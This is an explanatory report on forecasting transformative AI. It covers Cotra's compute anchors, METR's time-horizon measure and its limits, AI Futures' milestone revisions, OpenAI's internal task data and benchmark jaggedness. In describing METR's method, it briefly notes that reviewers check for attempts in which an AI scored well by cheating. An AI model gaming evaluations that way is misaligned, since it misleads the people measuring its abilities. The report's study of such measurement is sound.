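GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and Cotra's median for a brain-sized model with a medium horizon is close to 10^35. Growth of 3.6 times a year adds 0.556 orders of magnitude annually, and growth of 10.7 times adds 1.029, so crossing these twelve orders of magnitude takes

- 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years at 3.6 times a year, which leads to about 2042
- 12 / 1.029 = 11.7 years at 10.7 times a year, which leads to about 2032.

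The correction therefore brings the date forward by ten years. The requirement would have to be ten orders of magnitude higher to cancel the correction. Changing the anchor by three orders of magnitude moves the date by 5.4 years at the slower growth rate and 2.9 years at the faster one.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the choice of anchor matters little, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out and a model with only the medium horizon gives nearly the same median. This is true of the median, but the anchors still determine how likely a much earlier or later date is. The table applies both growth rates to Cotra's medians, starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

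| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Year at 3.6 times a year | Year at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

At the slower growth rate, the forecast dates for the short and long horizons are almost 13 years apart, which is more than the effect of correcting the growth rate. Faster growth reduces this gap to about seven years, so disagreements about the brain now make less difference to the forecast date.

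The later dates in the last column are probably too early, because physical compute cannot keep growing at this pace. To reach 10^35 FLOP of effective compute by 2032, a developer would need a training run of about 3 × 10^29 physical FLOP. Crox expects energy supply to become a serious constraint at around 10^29, and chip and data shortages at around 10^30. He estimates that by about 2030 each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of models. If growth in effective compute fell from 10.7 to 3.6 times a year in 2030, developers would reach 10^35 in 2033, about a year and a half later than without the slowdown. They would reach the long-horizon median in 2038.

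### What the 2030 date rests on

With corrected inputs, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 for AI that can do all the work in the economy. Crox reports that the original model gave 2040 and that Epoch AI's growth figures brought this forward only to late 2034, but he changed more than the growth rates. Astral Codex Ten nonetheless attributes the 2030 date to those figures, and treats it as a success for the method because correcting one or two inputs produces a forecast that would have looked prescient in 2020.

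The rest came from a lower requirement. Crox guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 per cent of the work in AI research, weighted by value. He put their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms, and used Davidson's estimate of the distance from partial to full automation to get a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP, down from Davidson's original 10^36. This change alone moves the date from 2040 to 2032, and both changes together move it to late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth and a range of assumptions, and got dates from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030.

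Crox admits that the 2.5 per cent figure is hard to ground in evidence. He relied partly on a METR test of AI research tasks, on which the best systems of late 2024 scored about as well as human researchers who had four hours for each task. His requirement therefore depends on how AI performed compared with people, and no longer directly on brain size, which set the threshold in Cotra's report.

The record since 2020 supports Cotra's view that effective compute is a useful measure of progress and that developers would keep paying to increase it. Getting this right in 2020 was an achievement, because many people then expected progress to depend on new ideas. The record gives much less support to her anchors. At the measured growth rate, developers passed the lifetime median in about 2025 without producing transformative AI, but she had given that anchor a weight of only 5 per cent. They have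 probably not yet reached the short-horizon median, so most of her estimates remain untested.

Astral Codex Ten considers the short horizon already ruled out, because METR finds that AI can do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds, yet AGI has not arrived. This confuses METR's time horizon, which measures what a finished system can do, with Cotra's horizon length, which concerns feedback during training. A model that learned mostly from quick feedback but can work for hours is evidence that training with short horizons can achieve more than she expected, which was one of her reasons for moving her median to 2040.

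The corrected date also matches what many forecasters now believe, but this is weak confirmation because they have seen the same growth figures, and some learned to think about the question from Cotra's report. Even if transformative AI arrives around 2030, that would not show that the brain was the right anchor, because a forecaster could have reached the same date by extrapolating AI's performance on human tasks instead.

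## Timing AI against human experts, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed rating AI systems by how long a human expert would need for the same work. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t per task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at tasks such as answering questions about a short passage, and a one-month AGI at writing a large computer program. A forecaster could then give one date for one-hour AGI and a later one for one-month AGI, instead of a single date for human-level AI.

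Comparing an AI system with experts on most cognitive tasks would take an enormous amount of work. METR has made expert time a practical measure by focusing mainly on software tasks.

### From timed experts to a time horizon

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon at a 50% success rate. METR measures this 50% time horizon in four steps.

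The method starts with a collection of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks. Each task has clear instructions and a result that a program can score. It must also be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which every repair reveals another fault.

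METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one programmer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half.

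In the third step, the AI attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run programs and see the results. Reviewers look for attempts in which the AI scored well by cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which the chance is 0.8, which works out at h × 0.25^(1/b). If b is 1, the 80% time horizon is a quarter of the 50% one, and if b is 0.5 it is a sixteenth.

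A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When GPT-5's time horizon was measured at 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

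### How fast the time horizon has grown

The table gives METR's January 2026 estimates for five models and its February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its later figures differ somewhat.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
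| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The time horizon doubled about every 196 days across all models since 2019, every 131 days among those released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. These rates depend on the tasks as well as the models. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 per cent, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, and the doubling time for models released since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89.

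METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

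If that pace continued from 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, the time horizon would reach a working month of 170 hours in spring 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours about a year later.

### Effective compute with a threshold from people

AI Futures, a group that prefers benchmark trends to comparisons with the brain, made the best-known attempt to decide what time horizon is long enough. In December 2025 it called METR's tasks the best benchmark available for forecasting very capable AI, and thought it reasonable to extend the trend for at least a few more years.

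The group's model keeps Cotra's projection of effective compute and replaces only the brain-based estimate of how much is needed. The forecaster estimates how the time horizon grows with effective compute, chooses the time horizon that the milestone requires, and finds the effective compute at which a model should reach that horizon.

The group tied METR's trend to effective compute because chips, money and energy may not keep growing at today's rates. METR had extended the trend by calendar date alone in a simple version. Suppose the time horizon has to double 12 more times and each tenfold increase in effective compute brings three doublings. Effective compute must then grow 10,000-fold, which takes just under four years at the 10.7-fold annual growth that Astral Codex Ten reported for recent years, and more than seven years at 3.6-fold growth. Extrapolating by date gives four years in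 both cases.

The model also allows AI to speed up AI research, and it allows each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last. The group argues that doublings will get easier because AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. The time horizon would then be infinite, and a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. At a constant four months per doubling, 12 doublings take 48 months, but they take only 29 if each one is 10 per cent quicker than the one before. METR's data give little support for easier doublings so far. In its 2025 paper, a constant doubling time fitted the results much better than a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

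### A milestone that avoids weighing every ability

AI Futures' first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. Because the milestone covers a single occupation, the group can focus on the abilities the employer needs and doesn't have to decide how to weigh mathematics against memory or social skill. METR's tasks are also close to the work such a coder would do. The milestone affects the dates forecast for later ones, since a company that has automated its coding can run experiments faster.

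AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later reworded the definition to say that a company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition is easier to satisfy than the earlier one, because a company might prefer AI without engineers to engineers without AI and still get far more done by keeping both.

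Coding is also only part of research, so the model has a separate measure for "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. An AI that also matches the best human researcher in research taste is a Superhuman AI Researcher. A later milestone requires AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which again raises the problem of comparing many abilities. AI Futures says its translation from research ability to general ability is very rough.

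In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, thought an AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years to replace a coding staff. By April 2026 the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded him that one year was enough. He had also shortened his estimate of how long the time horizon currently takes to double, from 5.5 months to four. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

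A simple extrapolation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's revisions matters. It can start from the 80% time horizon of 27 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and assume a working year of 2,000 hours.

- Reaching three years takes 13.7 doublings, which at 5.5 months each leads to early 2032.
- Reaching one year takes 12.1 doublings, which at four months each leads to late 2029.

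The lower threshold accounts for about nine months of this change and the faster doubling for about 18 months. Both dates are more than a year later than Kokotajlo's medians, because the simple calculation leaves out AI's help with research and any tendency for doublings to get easier.

The group's April 2025 model predicted a similar milestone for 2027 or 2028, while its December model predicted 2032. Most of that delay came from better modeling of how AI speeds up research, and new evidence about AI had a smaller effect. Because so few observations constrain such a model, changing its structure can move the predicted date by several years.

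### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report based its forecast on comparisons with the brain, has also begun to forecast with time horizons. In January 2026, she predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 hours.

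She expected AI to be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by then, but not a wedding for 100. She gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research and development, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. She gave a 5 per cent chance that an AI would be better than the top human expert in every field.

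By March, Cotra considered her forecasts for software much too low. Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months after Opus 4.5, had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra, who had since joined METR, did not take this figure literally and put more weight on the individual results. The model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. She no longer thought it plausible that agents would fail at half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that their time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

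The working week reported in November lies between Cotra's two forecasts. It is close to the 40 hours that she gave a 20 per cent chance of exceeding, and well short of 100. The comparison is inexact because METR changed its tasks, but a simple extrapolation would have done well. METR first reported 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5. Doubling that every seven months gives about 16 hours after a year, while doubling it every four months gives about 39. Cotra knew that progress might have sped up, but raised her median only a little to allow for it.

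### Limits of the measure

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Opus 4.5's was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects that reliability is the main weakness of today's systems and that a test with a 50 per cent pass mark doesn't address it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that a model may have nearly exhausted METR's tasks at 50 per cent and still have plenty of room to improve at 80 or 95 per cent.

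METR replies that the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates. If so, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% mainly delays the forecast date. Opus 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a gap of 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months at four months per doubling. Higher standards would mean a much longer delay. The curve that passes through those two values gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, more than 11 doublings below the 50% horizon. That figure is unreliable, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure it, but it shows how far the required reliability could move a forecast.

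The time horizon also varies between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but different time horizons, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a time horizon ten times shorter delays the crossing date by about 13 months, and the delay is longer in a field where progress is slower. A model with a 16-hour time horizon on software may still be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly, to use Marcus's example.

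METR has too few long tasks. In the January collection, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the durations of the other 26. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy" (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with those tasks.

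The human times are also open to question. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR says its times are probably longer than an expert would need for similar work in an ordinary job, because its contractors start each task without background knowledge. A new employee might need eight hours to repair a program that the person who wrote it could repair in one. An AI that matches the new employee would have an eight-hour time horizon by METR's method, but a one-hour time horizon if the program's writer set the human time.

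Witkin also stresses how little METR's tasks resemble real work. A program must be able to score them, which leaves little room for judgement about what counts as a good result. None involves cooperating or competing with others, few require careful use of scarce resources, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR acknowledges these differences. It found that AI did worse on its messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test.

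### Whether hours are a natural unit

A model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take human experts about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released within three months of it, could do tasks that take them about 12. If ability were proportional to hours, the improvement between these two models would be greater than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. If each doubling of the time horizon were instead an equal gain in ability, the improvement would be a little over one such gain among many. The test results are consistent with both interpretations.

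The exponential shape may also have a cause in human psychology. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time people need for a task, an AI that improves by a steady number of steps a year will have an exponentially growing time horizon. The curve would then reflect how people slow down on hard problems as much as how AI improves. A forecaster could still extrapolate it to a chosen number of hours, but it would be weaker evidence that AI ability itself is growing exponentially.

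Cotra raises a different problem with long tasks. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one bug, but a project that would take one person a year usually consists of shorter jobs that a team could share. If AI agents can do 80-hour jobs and coordinate well, they might complete projects of almost any size, and their time horizon in hours of solo work would rise sharply without much change in ability. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. One of her colleagues at METR has suggested replacing hours of solo work with the calendar time a large team would need.

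METR has also tried comparing AI with people by cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget, the AI achieves more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 on each 1 per cent increase in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt and estimated expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300. Money is a more natural unit than hours for a company deciding whom to employ, and this test includes the price of computing, which a time horizon leaves out. So far METR has tested the measure on only one narrow contest, and it regards its estimate of the human cost as very uncertain.

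### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Companies can avoid some of METR's difficulties by studying the work their own staff give to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

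Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, even within one company's research department. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories, from 69 per cent for communication to 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

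These results imply a much shorter time horizon than METR's. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the two October figures, with three hours and six hours as rough midpoints, gives a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours, compared with the working week reported for METR's tasks. The same calculation for March gives a little under an hour. The 50% time horizon on OpenAI's tasks therefore doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace. But the 80% time horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17, so the agents got better at long tasks faster than they became reliable at short ones. All these estimates are uncertain because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% estimates are especially uncertain because they lie well outside the measured range.

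The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more detailed data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% time horizon at about 16 minutes on OpenAI's tasks, after allowing for impossible requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes on Google's. He notes that estimates extending METR's trend to the newest models are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

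Part of the gap comes from METR's timing contractors rather than specialists. Naam cites an estimate that specialists can be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher an hour might count as a ten-hour task for METR. The remaining factor of three or four probably reflects the messiness of real work. On this evidence, METR's time horizon greatly overstates how long an agent can work unaided on a real company's research.

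The trend inside OpenAI is harder to interpret. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), researchers gave agents increasingly complex tasks over the year. If they assigned harder work as the agents improved, the success rates would understate the improvement. The rates could also overstate it, since researchers may learn not to give agents the tasks they fail. The main advantage of an artificial test like METR's is that every model in a comparison gets the same tasks.

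Researchers value the agents despite a success rate below one half. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. An agent that often fails can still save time if a researcher can run several at once and quickly discard bad results.

### Measuring the speed of research instead

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of AI Futures were dissatisfied with relying on time horizons. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) listed "huge weaknesses" of the method they had adopted the previous December. They did not know which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. Forecasters also disagreed about how much the doubling of time horizons would speed up, which led to vastly different dates.

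They now preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extrapolated the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

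This threshold is easier to justify than a time horizon of one year or three, but its current value is harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, starting from 1.2 gives a forecast of spring 2029, and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027.

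The authors also added a method based on the leading AI company's revenue, which is easy to measure but has no obvious threshold. They still used each method to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires, and combined all three in a weighted average.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their dates again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR examined internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The forecasters called this very unexpected. All of them now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving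 before 2029.

That is a large change to base on one uncertain estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR's calculation also relies on an index of easily verified tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. If they are right, AI is contributing less to its own progress than the new forecast assumes, and the feedback that produces a date in 2027 is weaker.

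The forecast also assumes that AI will soon match the best people at research taste, and METR's November update included a small test of a related skill, designing new evaluations of AI. The models tested could finish a working week's worth of software tasks, but METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review.

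## Where AI is ahead of people and where it is behind

The contrast METR found in November between models' programming and their evaluation designs is an example of jaggedness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who wrote about a "jagged frontier" in 2023 after an experiment with consultants, and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who took up the word in 2024.

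### Weaknesses that have disappeared

Examples of jaggedness go out of date quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) found that AI has repeatedly risen from well below an expert baseline to match or exceed it within one or two years. The table combines that paper's figures with later ones from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize is the foundation that runs the successors to Chollet's ARC puzzles.

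| Test | Human result | Early AI result | Later AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 65% for experts | 39% in late 2023 | 88% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | At least two people solved each puzzle | Under 5% in 2025 | 90% in July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | Baseline set at 100% | Under 1% in March 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the set-up |

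The last of these changes took about six months. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models mistook a new game for one they knew from training, or finished a level without learning the rules they would need for the next. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was writing compact notes on each game's objects and rules and using them to plan its moves.

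A failure by a model from 2024 or 2025 is therefore weak evidence about models from late 2026, unless someone has repeated the test on them.

### Mathematics and science

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a collection of advanced mathematics problems. Measuring how far ahead of people this puts the model would require a human score on the same problems, and it is not obvious whose score to use. Research mathematicians specialise, so one who can solve a problem in number theory may not know how to begin one in geometry. A model could outscore every individual mathematician on the whole set but score lower than a team with the right specialist for each problem.

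The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, allows a clearer comparison because people and AI attempt the same new problems. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language and the computers ran for days. A year later the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, an officially certified gold-medal score, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. Kelly and colleagues note that AI has since helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

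In science, whether AI is ahead depends on whether it is compared with experts in their own fields or with one person across all fields. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, and human experts score about 90 per cent in their own fields, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The best model scored 48.4 per cent in February 2026, up from 8.3 per cent at the exam's launch in January 2025. That put it behind a chemist on the chemistry questions. But it was probably already far ahead of any one person on the whole exam, since no chemist could score close to 90 per cent on a test that also includes questions about Greek mythology.

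### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to learn something new from little experience, which Chollet considered central to intelligence. It consists of 135 games on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

The score depends on how many actions the AI needs. For each level it completes, the score is

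(human baseline actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 100 per cent. An AI that takes 60 actions where the human baseline is 30 scores 25 per cent on that level. Later levels count for more.

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public without selecting them for skill, according to *VISTA* (2026). Ten first-time players tried each game for up to 30 minutes, and the organisers kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets the baseline for each level at roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This leaves out everyone who got stuck, so the baseline is better than a typical first-time player's performance. Some people who finish also fall well short of 100 per cent, since taking 1.5 times as many actions as the baseline gives a score of 44 per cent.

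The baseline was stricter when the test came out. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that it was then the second-best of the ten players. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 per cent at that time, and R&D World later listed it at 0.50 per cent. The change of baseline could account for the whole increase, because the formula squares the ratio. A baseline with 41 per cent more actions therefore doubles every score below the maximum.

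GPT-6 Astra's score depended mostly on its harness, the software that passes information between a model and the game. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored up to 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. In one run with this harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent with the adapter.

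The harness had already made a large difference to the score of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 7.8 per cent with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. It scored 38.3 per cent when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed older material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes a threefold gain to these settings, so part of the nearly fivefold difference must have another cause. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and nobody developed them for the test.

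The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other because it treats every company's model the same way. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the same harness, the scores are 62.7 and 7.8 per cent. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago without writing it down.

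With the adapter, Astra learned these games from fewer actions than people did, but that count doesn't include experience from before the game. Margondai and colleagues note that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes this earlier experience into account, so people may still be ahead by that definition.

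Developers may also have trained newer models on similar games. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic built after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, scored 30.2 per cent on that test. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that genre of game, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

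### Easy questions, asked more than once

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for AI's weaknesses on easy tasks. They began with widely shared social media posts about silly mistakes by AI and wrote new questions of the same kind. One task is to look at several coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another is to give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The test has 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions of a task.

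The best five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and all five succeeded at least once in every family. When the researchers required consistent success across a family, the five models' average fell to 85.8 per cent, and the best model reached 92.4 per cent. The weakest of 12 representative models scored 18.6 per cent on this stricter measure. Almost three quarters of all wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

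Small error rates add up when every attempt has to succeed. If a model gets each prompt right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets four in a row right 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). This could explain much of the fall from about 97 to about 86 per cent, and the same effect applies to people. *VISTA* reports that 16 adults with university degrees averaged 95 per cent on the maze questions in a test called BabyVision. Under the same assumptions, such a person would get four mazes in a row right only 81 per cent of the time. Independence is doubtful in both cases, since some questions are harder than others, but an AI that makes some mistakes is not necessarily less reliable than a person.

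The way the researchers chose their questions also affects the result. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Humanity's Last Exam used a similar filter for difficult questions, automatically rejecting any that the AI models of the time could answer. Someone could just as easily build a test from simple tasks that people often get wrong, such as multiplying two six-digit numbers without paper, and people would do very badly on it. A test built from one side's mistakes can show that a weakness exists, but not how often it matters in ordinary use.

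Even these weaknesses are shrinking. The researchers chose their questions in May and June 2026, and Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, published in November, describes significant progress by leading models over the previous six months. Google invited the public to submit new everyday questions that models still get wrong, which should keep the test difficult but will make it harder to track progress on a fixed set of questions.

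### Professional and physical work

In most jobs, people aren't given clear questions with one right answer. OpenAI's GDPval is closer to such work than the tests above. Each of its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations, produces a piece of work such as a report. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and compared work by people and AI without knowing which was which.

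Margondai and colleagues report that the best model of 2025 equalled or beat the human expert in just under half of the tasks. They also report that performance roughly tripled from the 2024 models to the 2025 ones, and they trust this trend more than the absolute level of performance because the graders often disagreed. They criticise the popular claim that AI does such tasks a hundred times faster and more cheaply, since it leaves out the time people spend describing the task, checking the result and fitting it into the rest of their work.

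Newer models have probably passed the halfway mark on GDPval, but outsiders cannot confirm this for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published no result for it, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

AI has done worse on jobs that take a long time. In TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, the best agents completed about 30 per cent of 175 tasks unaided. The tasks involved browsing, programming and messaging simulated colleagues. In Vending-Bench, a simple simulated business, every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of mistakes and never recovered. These failures had no clear connection with the limits on how much text a model could take in, so running out of memory did not explain them.

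Both studies tested models that are now old. OpenAI's October 2026 figures on its own researchers' tasks suggest that this weakness has shrunk but not disappeared.

A professional also needs to know when to ask for help. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which language models usually gave their confidence as 80 to 100 per cent, whether or not they were right. A junior accountant can mark the 5 per cent of entries she is unsure about, so that her manager checks only those. If an AI gets 5 per cent of its entries wrong but reports high confidence in all of them, somebody has to check every entry.

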